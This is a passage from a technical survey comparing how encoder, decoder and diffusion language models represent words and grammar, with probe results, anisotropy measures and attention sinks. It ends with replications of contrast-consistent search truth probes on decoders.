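| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| BERT-Base (encoder) | Word identity | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
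| DeBERTa-v3-Large (encoder) | Word identity | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 Small (decoder) | Word identity | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | Word identity | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection is the clearest case of pattern transfer in the study. A linear probe can read it at every depth in both kinds of model, and the nonlinear probe does no better. The causal mask hinders decoders little here because English usually marks inflection on the word itself, as in "walked" or "dogs". Context matters more where two forms share a spelling, such as the infinitive and present-tense "walk", which Li and Subramani did not test separately. Even there, decoders may not be at much of a disadvantage. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Acs and colleagues of two multilingual encoders, in which the words before a target helped more with its morphology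 than the words after it.

Word identity scores fall from start to end by 35 points in BERT-Base and 61 in DeBERTa, but by only 12 in Llama. Llama's smaller drop may reflect its size rather than its decoder architecture. GPT-2 Small is also a decoder, and its scores stay within six points of BERT-Base's at every depth. Both models have 12 layers, and GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters to BERT-Base's 110 million. Llama has more than sixty times as many parameters as either.

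DeBERTa's steep fall may be due more to its training objective than to bidirectional attention. DeBERTa-v3 learns to detect words that a second network has swapped into the text, so its last layer only has to encode a yes or no at each position. The task doesn't require the final hidden state to keep the word's identity.

The comparison only weakly supports the prediction that a decoder's last layers lose the identity of the current word. GPT-2 Small loses more than BERT-Base over the last quarter of the network, 8.8 points against 5.7, but BERT-Base loses more overall and ends lower. Perhaps a model can lose a word's identity even without pressure to discard it. De Vries and colleagues expected word identity to return in BERT's last layers, as the model converts its generalisations back into word pieces, but in BERT-Base it is at its lowest there.

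#### Subtracting the random labels

Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task on every probe. For word identity at the last layer, the figures are:

| Model | Real lemmas | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 50.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 30.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 53.0 | 40.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 63.2 | 11.7 |

Llama leads BERT-Base by 24.2 points on real lemmas and by 22.6 on random labels, so their selectivity differs by only 1.6 points. Most of Llama's lead is therefore not specific to lemmas. Its hidden states are more than five times as wide as BERT-Base's, so a linear probe has many more weights for each class and can more easily fit almost any labelling of words.

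Li and Subramani describe the selectivity for word identity as near zero and take it as a sign of memorisation. The English values are mostly between 5 and 18 points, so "low" would be more accurate. The control task is also nearly the same as the real one. Both require the probe to identify the word, and the real task differs mainly in giving "walk" and "walked" the same answer. Low selectivity therefore suggests that the probe identifies individual word forms and gains little from any shared representation of the lemma, but it doesn't show that word identity is missing.

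For inflection, selectivity is much higher and rises with depth, from 34.8 to 60.9 points in BERT-Base and from 4.1 to 49.7 in Llama. Accuracy on inflection barely changes across these layers, so nearly all of the rise in selectivity comes from a falling control score. Individual words become harder to recognise in deeper layers, which makes the random labels harder to fit and explains both findings.

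Memorisation could also account for much of the nonlinear probe's extra accuracy. The nonlinear probe predicts word identity more accurately than the linear probe, especially in later layers, but in most models and layers its selectivity is no better, and often worse. Li and Subramani at one point concluded that models store word identity in an increasingly nonlinear form. In the published abstract, they make the more modest claim that word identity weakens with depth.

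#### Other languages and other confounds

Li and Subramani ran the same experiments in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, and saw the same split between inflection and word identity. Turkish was the hardest, with accuracy on word identity falling from about 95% to 25% and accuracy on inflection at 85–92%, compared with 90% or more in English, German, French and Russian. For these five languages they used Qwen2.5, mT5 and the Goldfish models, which are small decoders each trained on a single language with the same amount of text. None of these models is encoder-only. The results are good evidence that the pattern holds across languages in decoders, but the comparison between encoders and decoders covers only English and three encoders, two of which are BERT models.

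Differences in training data also make the models hard to compare. By the paper's estimates, BERT saw 12.6 billion tokens and Llama 3.1 saw 15 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. The amount of training affects these measurements even within one decoder. When Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, word identity was easier to read in early checkpoints than in later ones, while selectivity increased with training. BERT and DeBERTa also split words into more pieces than GPT-2 and Qwen do, so the last token of a word is more often a fragment in the encoders.

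### Readable grammar and grammatical behaviour

Comparing two models by their probe scores assumes that the scores have some connection with what the models can do. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for grammar on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder.

Their main tool was the structural probe, which tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that attaches each word to the word it depends on. If $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree, the probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

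$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}.$$

Joining the words closest together gives a predicted tree, and the probe's score is the share of true links that the tree contains. A second probe restricts the form of $B$, and a third directly predicts which word each word depends on. Before fitting the probes, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's input vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. They then chose the best layer for each model. In most models the structural probe did best in the first half of the network, though T5 3B scored above 70% at its thirteenth layer and poorly at most others.

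Agarwal and colleagues measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one with a single error, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A decoder provides this probability directly, as the product of its next-token probabilities. For encoders and encoder-decoders, the researchers used a substitute: they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model assigned to the hidden tokens.

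None of the three probes was a statistically significant predictor of a model's overall BLiMP score. Scoring ten points higher on the structural probe was associated with scoring about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the regression explained roughly 5% of the variation between models. The estimated effect for the third probe was zero. On subject-verb agreement, where a tree ought to help most, the relationship was slightly negative and far from significant.

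Anaphor agreement, which includes matching words like "herself" to the right noun, did show a significant link. But Agarwal and colleagues had also trained a control probe without using syntax trees. It predicted the distances between words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Its results predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms. With 13 phenomena and several probes, an isolated correlation is weak evidence that the syntax in the hidden states causes the behaviour.

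They also compared the probe's results with the model's on individual sentences. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", choosing the right verb should depend on the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, the probe's success at finding the relevant link matched the model's success on the pair only 40–60% of the time, close to a coin toss.

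This result supports only limited conclusions. Overall BLiMP scores range only from about 78% to 86%, so a modest relationship would be hard to detect with 32 models. Agarwal and colleagues also made no interventions, so their study doesn't show that models ignore the structure the probes find. They fitted one regression to all three architectures together. The link could be stronger among encoders than among decoders, but seven encoders are too few to find out, especially since three are different sizes of ELECTRA, which is trained to spot replaced words.

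The finding still calls for serious caution about transfer. If a probe recovers more of the tree from RoBERTa than from Llama, that doesn't show that RoBERTa has learned more grammar, because its representation may simply suit the probe better.

### How much architecture explains

Surveys also disagree about whether architecture affects linguistic ability. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 29 models, including T5, BART, ALBERT and several sizes of GPT, on the oLMpics benchmark and on psycholinguistic datasets. Earlier work had set up oLMpics for masked models, so they had to adapt it for autoregressive ones. They concluded that architecture, directionality, training set size and training objective do not predict a model's linguistic capabilities.

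*Holmes*, a benchmark that draws on more than 200 probing datasets, covers more than 50 models. Linguistic competence rose with model size, but architecture and instruction tuning also had significant effects, mainly in morphology and syntax.

Much of the disagreement between the two surveys is probably due to their measuring different things. Lialin and colleagues scored the models' answers, and a decoder can answer well as long as the information reaches its last token. Holmes uses probes on hidden states. Many questions of morphology and syntax concern individual words, and the causal mask restricts what a decoder can represent in the hidden state at a word. Architecture affected the probe results but not the answers, as one would expect if encoders and decoders differ mostly in where they hold information.

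Later decoders have cast doubt on one conclusion of *Life after BERT*. Without extra training, none of the 29 models it tested could answer questions that required combining facts, and Lialin and colleagues suggested that existing pre-training objectives could not teach this skill. Later decoders still start with next-token prediction, and they answer such questions routinely. Much of their training comes after that stage, so their success doesn't show that next-token prediction alone teaches the skill, but the earlier models' failure was clearly weak evidence about what the architectures could learn.

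The confound between architecture and size has become worse since then, because almost nobody trains very large BERT-type encoders. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares how five encoders and five decoders represent psycholinguistic features of words. The encoders have between 304 and 570 million parameters, and the decoders between 14 and 32 billion. The smallest decoder is about 25 times the size of the largest encoder, and all five decoders have hidden states at least 2.8 times as wide as that encoder's. Statistical adjustment can't separate architecture from size in this sample, because the two kinds of model don't overlap in size.

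Adding more released models to a survey adds less independent evidence than the model count suggests. The 25 models in Li and Subramani's study include base and instruction-tuned versions of the same decoders, and several sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. These related models share training data and design choices, so testing them is closer to measuring a few model families repeatedly than to testing 25 independent models.

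Surveys are much better at establishing similarities than at explaining differences. When probes can read inflection from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, the result is more convincing because the models differ in size, data and date, provided the probe or the dataset didn't create the pattern. A single counterexample can also be enough to reject an explanation. For example, word identity fades quickly in GPT-2 Small, a decoder, so fast fading isn't unique to encoders. But even BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small, which are about as similar as any released encoder and decoder, differ in attention, objective, training text and vocabulary. A gap of a few points between them could come from any of these four differences.

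## The geometry of hidden states and where attention collects

A probe's score depends partly on the geometry of the hidden states it is given (their length, their direction and how many directions they vary along). Models differ far more in this geometry than in how well a probe can predict inflection from their hidden states. Much of the difference in geometry comes from a few tokens that carry little meaning but have extremely long hidden-state vectors or receive most of the attention.

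### Two ways to measure anisotropy

Hidden states are anisotropic if they favour some directions over others. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of unrelated tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are all at right angles, so their average cosine is 0. If each vector gets a fourth coordinate of 10, every pair has a dot product of 100 and every vector has a squared length of 101, so the average cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. The differences between the vectors stay the same. Researchers call a coordinate like the fourth, with values far larger than the rest, an outlier dimension.

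Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, used a different measure. They subtracted the average vector and then calculated how much of the remaining variance lay along the single strongest direction. The two measures can disagree completely, even on the toy vectors:

| Toy vectors | Average cosine | Variance along the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0 | 50% |
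| All three with a fourth coordinate of 10 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Only the first with a fourth coordinate of 10 | 0 | 99% |

Subtracting the average removes a coordinate that all the vectors share, so that coordinate doesn't affect the second measure. If only one vector has the large coordinate, the average cosine stays at 0, but that vector accounts for nearly all the variance.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between random words, and found it in almost every layer of BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The upper layers of BERT and ELMo were also generally more anisotropic than the lower ones, although BERT's second-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

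Razzhigaev and colleagues compared three encoder families (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) with decoders including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. Anisotropy was fairly even across the encoders' layers but peaked in the middle layers of every decoder. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, two decoders with saved training checkpoints, anisotropy grew during training and then levelled off.

GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its last layer when measured by average cosine, and in its middle layers when measured by variance share. Both results can be right, because a component that all words share would raise the average cosine at the end of the network, and a few extreme tokens would raise the variance share in the middle. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adds estimates of the local dimension of the space that the states occupy and reports a third pattern. The encoder it studies compresses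 strongly in the middle layers, while the decoders expand first and contract sharply at the end. Any claim that one architecture is more compressed than the other therefore needs to name the measure used.

### Collapse in the middle layers

Effective dimensionality is the number of directions it takes to account for a given share of the variance. Li and Subramani counted these directions in the first, middle and last layers of their English models:

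| Model | Width of hidden state | Directions for 50% of variance | Directions for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (encoder) | 768 | 123, 100, 88 | 461, 451, 446 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large (encoder) | 1,024 | 196, 133, 29 | 688, 635, 423 |
| Gemma 2 2B (decoder) | 2,304 | 216, 8, 11 | 1,129, 794, 611 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | 4,096 | 373, 240, 35 | 1,722, 2,051, 1,119 |
| OLMo 2 7B (decoder) | 4,096 | 404, 310, 41 | 1,772, 2,279, 1,550 |
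| GPT-2 Small (decoder) | 768 | 37, 1, 1 | 402, 1, 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (decoder) | 1,536 | 184, 1, 9 | 835, 1, 452 |
| Pythia 6.9B (decoder) | 4,096 | 391, 1, 96 | 1,952, 1, 1,925 |

Hidden states reportedly compress gradually in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, but collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In the collapsed layers, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. On these figures, decoders differ from one another as much as they differ from encoders, and Llama is much closer to BERT than to Pythia. "Gradual" is a loose description, though, because it takes more directions to account for 90% of the variance in the middle of Llama and OLMo 2 than at the start, and just eight directions account for half the variance in Gemma's middle layer.

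The collapse coincides with outlier dimensions. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

Yet Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a severe collapse in Llama 3 8B as well. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different tokens. Li and Subramani took hidden states only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the start-of-text token, whose hidden state in the middle layers can be hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others.

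They prove that one such token is enough to cause a collapse. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The squared components of all the states along the long one's direction add up to $M + \alpha R$, so the strongest direction must have at least this share of the total:

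$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

If the first of 100 tokens has a hidden state 100 times as long as each of the others, the share is at least 99%. The proof doesn't involve the causal mask, so a hidden state this much longer than the others would have the same effect in an encoder.

To test the cause directly, they also removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start-of-text token in Llama 3 8B. The token's hidden state then stayed within twice the length of other tokens' hidden states, and the collapse disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that these huge values emerge abruptly in one layer.

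Part of the split among decoders may therefore come from their tokenizers. The standard tokenizers for Llama and Gemma put a start-of-text token before the sentence, but those for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't. The first word then takes that position, and if it was a noun, verb or adjective, Li and Subramani's sample would have included its enormous hidden state. Dropping the first word of every sentence would test this conjecture, which may not account for OLMo 2. Results from more recent models also suggest that the split isn't a fixed difference between families. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, variance became less evenly spread over directions after the early layers, then more evenly spread again later.

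Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) call this drop and recovery a "compression valley" in *Layer by Layer*. They found a pronounced valley in autoregressive models and milder changes in BERT. They attribute the valley to the training objective because autoregressive image models showed it too. But autoregressive models usually also process their input in one direction, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the objective from that of attention. Mamba, an autoregressive model without attention, also changed markedly in its middle layers, so attention is unlikely to be the only cause.

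Compression doesn't seem to explain why middle layers are useful. When Skean and colleagues used each layer's hidden states as text embeddings on 32 tasks, at least one middle layer beat the last layer on nearly all of them, in both BERT and the decoders.

### Attention sinks

The start-of-text token is also an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little meaning. Encoders have attention sinks too. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded the attention of its 144 heads. BERT's input starts with a special token, [CLS], and has another, [SEP], after each of its two text segments. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Had attention been spread evenly over a typical 128-token passage, the two [SEP] tokens would together have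 received about 1/64 of it. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas.

In decoders, the attention sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 and used it to make models more efficient on long inputs. Under the causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. If it is a start-of-text token, its hidden state is also the same in every prompt, because it can attend only to itself.

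Attention sinks can move in masked diffusion models. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) examined three of these models. In LLaDA, sinks formed on punctuation, white space and mask tokens, often stayed in place for several steps, and then vanished or appeared elsewhere. In Dream, which started out as an autoregressive model, sinks often began at the rightmost mask token and moved left as the model filled in text. Sinks in MMaDA mostly stayed still, so bidirectional attention doesn't always produce moving sinks.

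*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attention floating" for the same behaviour. The paper compares two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two decoders, Llama and Qwen. In both decoders, a single start-of-text token received a very large share of attention across the layers, whereas in the diffusion models a smaller share was spread over several tokens. In the first layer of one diffusion model, the position with the most attention moved from around 17 to 34 and then to 46 during generation.

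The two teams disagree about which tokens collect attention. Mask tokens make up 37% of the sinks that Rulli and colleagues found in LLaDA. Most of the floating tokens that Dai and colleagues counted were line breaks, and only about 2% were mask tokens. Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in each head separately, while Dai and colleagues averaged over heads first, which may explain some of the gap. The teams also used different inputs.

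Dai and colleagues argue that floating attention helps diffusion models use information in their input. Adding retrieved documents to questions raised average scores by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. But the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't alter where attention went, so it can't show that floating caused the larger gains.

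### Heads that have nothing to add

One explanation could cover all these cases. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant to its function. It can still add almost nothing to the hidden state if it puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

In BERT, one head links direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues found that words other than nouns, to which this function doesn't apply, mostly attend to [SEP] in that head. They also found that at [SEP] itself, heads put more than 90% of their attention on the [SEP] tokens, so [SEP] can't be gathering much information about the segment for other heads to read. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] had little effect on BERT's masked loss. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites further evidence, in which the special tokens look less important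 once researchers account for the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

The other models fit the same account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the value vectors of the start-of-text token in decoders as close to zero. For diffusion models, *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks have shorter value vectors than other tokens, with average lengths of 2.36 versus 7.60 in LLaDA and 3.15 versus 7.79 in Dream.

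Zhang and colleagues then gave diffusion models a stable place for attention to collect. They added one token that all others could attend to but that could attend only to itself, so it couldn't pick up any content from them. The models learned to direct much of their attention to it. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, improved from 35.2 to 48.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Most other scores rose too, though a few fell. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the beginning. In a bidirectional model, having a stable place for attention seems to matter more than where it is, whereas the causal mask largely limits a decoder to the first token.

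A harder test is to take the sinks away. Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sinks and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Nothing blocked | 1 sink blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Dream 7B (masked diffusion) | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

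Blocking attention to a sink token forces its share of attention onto the other tokens. If a head had 90% of its weight on the sink, every other weight becomes ten times as large, and a head that added almost nothing now adds a strong and probably irrelevant signal. This may be why blocking the sink ruins Llama, while the BERT test, which made only small changes in attention to [SEP], had little effect. Diffusion models have other sinks, which would explain why LLaDA lost little until ten were removed.

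Rulli and colleagues suggest another reason for the diffusion models' robustness. These models keep only their most confident predictions at each step, so they may postpone the tokens that a missing sink affects. The researchers also had to select sinks somewhat differently in Llama. The results fit the do-nothing account but don't rule out others, such as the view that sinks serve as fixed reference points for the rest of the text.

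By the stricter standards of transfer, the pattern holds across all three kinds of model, and short value vectors suggest that they share at least part of a mechanism. The link between sinks and enormous hidden states is less general so far, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues established it only in decoders. In Llama 3 8B, the intervention that removed the collapse also removed the sink.

### Comparing similarities, probes and attention maps

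Raw cosine similarities aren't comparable between models. If the hidden states for "dog" in two sentences have a similarity of 0.95, they are nearly the same in a model where random words average 0.1, but less alike than two random words in a model where the average is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for each layer.

After this correction, words in the same GPT-2 sentence were no more alike than random words, while words in the same BERT sentence were more alike. The measure is unreliable in both models, so this may not reflect a difference between architectures. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity between random words is close to 1, so the corrected score can't rise much above 0. In BERT, the measure compares each word with the average of its sentence, which includes the word itself. Ten vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have a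 pairwise similarity of 0, but each has a similarity of about 0.32 with their average. BERT's corrected scores, mostly a little above 0.20, could therefore come partly from including each word in the average.

Subtracting the average vector is another common correction. It removes a component that all tokens share but leaves a single extreme token in place, as the toy vectors show. Excluding the first token and any special tokens solves most of that problem in BERT and in decoders.

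A linear probe can recover inflection from GPT-2 Small's middle layer even though one direction holds over 90% of the variance there. But some researchers reduce hidden states to their highest-variance directions before probing. Keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the variance would leave 451 of 768 in BERT-Base's middle layer but only one in GPT-2 Small's, and most of what a probe could have used in GPT-2 Small would be lost.

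Penalties on a probe's weights also depend on scale. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the linear probe that Li and Subramani used shrinks its fit along a direction of strength $\sigma$ by a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

The same $\lambda$ can be negligible for one model and severe for another whose hidden states have smaller values. Rescaling each coordinate before fitting makes the comparison fairer. Scale also matters for interventions, since a steering vector of a given length is a smaller relative change to a longer hidden state.

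Attention maps have to be interpreted differently in each kind of model. Large weights on [SEP] in BERT, or on the first token in a decoder, usually carry little information about the sentence. In a masked diffusion model, researchers would have to identify such attention sinks again at every layer and denoising step. Multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the corresponding value vector is simpler, because it discounts sinks wherever they appear.

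## Replicating unsupervised truth probes on decoders

A truth probe that works on an encoder has a fair chance of working on a decoder too, because a decoder's last token can draw on the whole statement. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a useful test case. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and tested it on two encoders, three encoder-decoders and one decoder. Later researchers have tried it on larger and newer decoders.

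### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS answers yes-or-no questions from a model's hidden states without using any correct answers. Researchers write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that one text is true and the other false. They run the model on both texts and keep the hidden state at the last token of each, $h^+$ for the "yes" text and $h^-$ for the "no" text.

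The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove most of it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average state of each group:

$$\tilde h^+ = h^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h^- = h^- - \mu^-.$$

A linear probe then turns each state into a probability that its text is true, using a function $\sigma$ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

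$$p^+ = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde h^+ + b), \qquad p^- = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde h^- + b).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make it small by giving every statement 0.5, so the confidence term favours probes that put one of the two probabilities close to 0. To answer a question, the researchers average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and count an average above 0.5 as "yes".

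Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the final word and one for truth. The cat texts give (5, 2) and (−5, −1.5), and the group averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting the averages leaves (0, 2) and (0, −1.5). A probe that uses only the truth number gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18. The consistency term is about 0.004 and the confidence term about 0.033, so the loss is 0.037. The averaged answer is 0.85, or "yes". A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would have a loss of 0.25, and the best constant guess, 0.4, would have a loss of 0.20.

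The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the sign of the truth number changes the probabilities to 0.12 and 0.82, lowers the loss to 0.018, and changes the answer to "no". Burns and colleagues scored both possible labellings on the test set and kept the better one, so their accuracies use one bit of information from the correct answers. They also describe a way to avoid this. If two statements fall on opposite sides, joining them with "and" must produce a false statement, so the side it falls on is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

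### Six models and a supervised ceiling

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning, with about nine prompts for each. They used hidden states from the last layer. For encoder-decoder models, they chose between the encoder and the decoder mainly by which gave the lower loss. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of hidden states, and the shortfall is its accuracy minus that of CCS.

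| Model | Hidden states from | Model's own answers | CCS | Supervised probe | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-J | Decoder | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| T5 | Encoder half | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| T0 | Decoder half | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 12.9 |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder half | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 7.7 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 7.6 |

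T0 had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages. Across the other models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

CCS falls furthest short of the supervised probe in RoBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-J, a decoder, and comes closest in DeBERTa, another encoder. RoBERTa and GPT-J also have the lowest supervised scores, so their hidden states may contain less usable information about the answers. But that doesn't fully explain the shortfalls, because CCS also recovers a smaller share of the supervised probe's advantage over chance in these two models. If chance is 50%, it recovers about 40% in RoBERTa and GPT-J, compared with about 80% in DeBERTa and UnifiedQA.

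Fine-tuning, rather than architecture, may explain why the shortfall differs between models. UnifiedQA is T5 with extra training on question answering, which raised CCS accuracy from 71.5% to 82.1% and cut the shortfall from 13.1 points to 7.7. GPT-J was trained only on next-token prediction. Even plain T5 has a smaller shortfall than GPT-J, but T5 is nearly twice as large, and the comparison is between T5's encoder half and a decoder.

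Fine-tuning alone can't explain RoBERTa's result. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, because encoders can't easily answer questions without such a step. CCS did well only on DeBERTa, and it doesn't always need the fine-tuning. On Amazon reviews, it reached 93.7% on DeBERTa with masked training alone, compared with 94% on the fine-tuned version. In the masked-only test, the word "positive" or "negative" was in the middle of the prompt, but the probe still read the last token. Reading an answer from the model's output at that same token gave 71.6%.

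*Cognitive Dissonance* argues that when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the gap comes from differences in calibration and probably doesn't show that the model knows more than it says. These differences seem to arise because the probe has learned from many examples while the model answers without any. The results from Burns and colleagues partly fit this account. The models' answers initially averaged 62.8% accuracy, 8.4 points below CCS. Adjusting the answers so that each option came up half the time cut CCS's lead to 4.0 points.

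### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues wanted CCS to find the right answer even when a model's output was wrong. To test this, they put absurd answers before each question, including that telescopes work by emitting eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

| Model | Own answers, no prefix | Own answers, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
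| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The paper's claim that CCS withstands misleading prompts is based on UnifiedQA, where the misleading prefix lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers by 9.5 points while CCS gained 1.7. The prefix barely misled the other models. GPT-J's answers improved, so the experiment doesn't test whether CCS withstands misleading prompts on a decoder. In DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than the model's own answers did.

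Even in UnifiedQA, CCS held up only in the encoder half. In the decoder half, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The drop could reflect the difference between bidirectional and left-to-right processing, or the decoder half being closer to the output. Burns and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they found that CCS worked better on middle layers than on final ones in both T5 and UnifiedQA. They also found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one, so UnifiedQA may have been responding to unfamiliar input more than copying falsehoods.

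### GPT-J's last layer

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) repeated the work on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so missing information would not explain a CCS failure.

In the original experiments, each text ended with the proposed answer. Roger tested the effect of adding more after it. Adding a full stop made no difference in either model. But when the text continued with "That's right!" or a request for a grade, CCS sometimes did much worse on GPT-J's last layer. UnifiedQA's encoder was unaffected, and its last layer remained the best one to read. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, reading the layer eight before the last restored much of the lost accuracy.

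Roger tentatively suggests that a decoder's last layers discard information that doesn't help predict the next token, as the next-token loss would lead us to expect. The truth of the answer may affect what follows "Are cats mammals? Yes", but after "Mark for this question:" the model is predicting a mark. However, logistic regression still did well at GPT-J's last layer with this suffix, which Roger couldn't explain. The last layer therefore hadn't discarded the information, which was still linearly readable. Perhaps the suffix made truth a less prominent difference between the two texts, which would affect a method without labels much more than one with them.

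If so, GPT-J did poorly in 2022 partly because Burns and colleagues read its last layer. That layer is a reasonable choice for an encoder whose output feeds a decoder, but a poor default for a model that predicts the next token. Without a suffix, though, GPT-J's middle layers were only slightly better than its last, so the choice of layer doesn't fully explain the poor result. Bashkansky and colleagues also investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models. They improved its performance by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen, so some of the weakness was in the method. They also studied the effect of putting several examples in the prompt.

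#### Random probes and twenty directions

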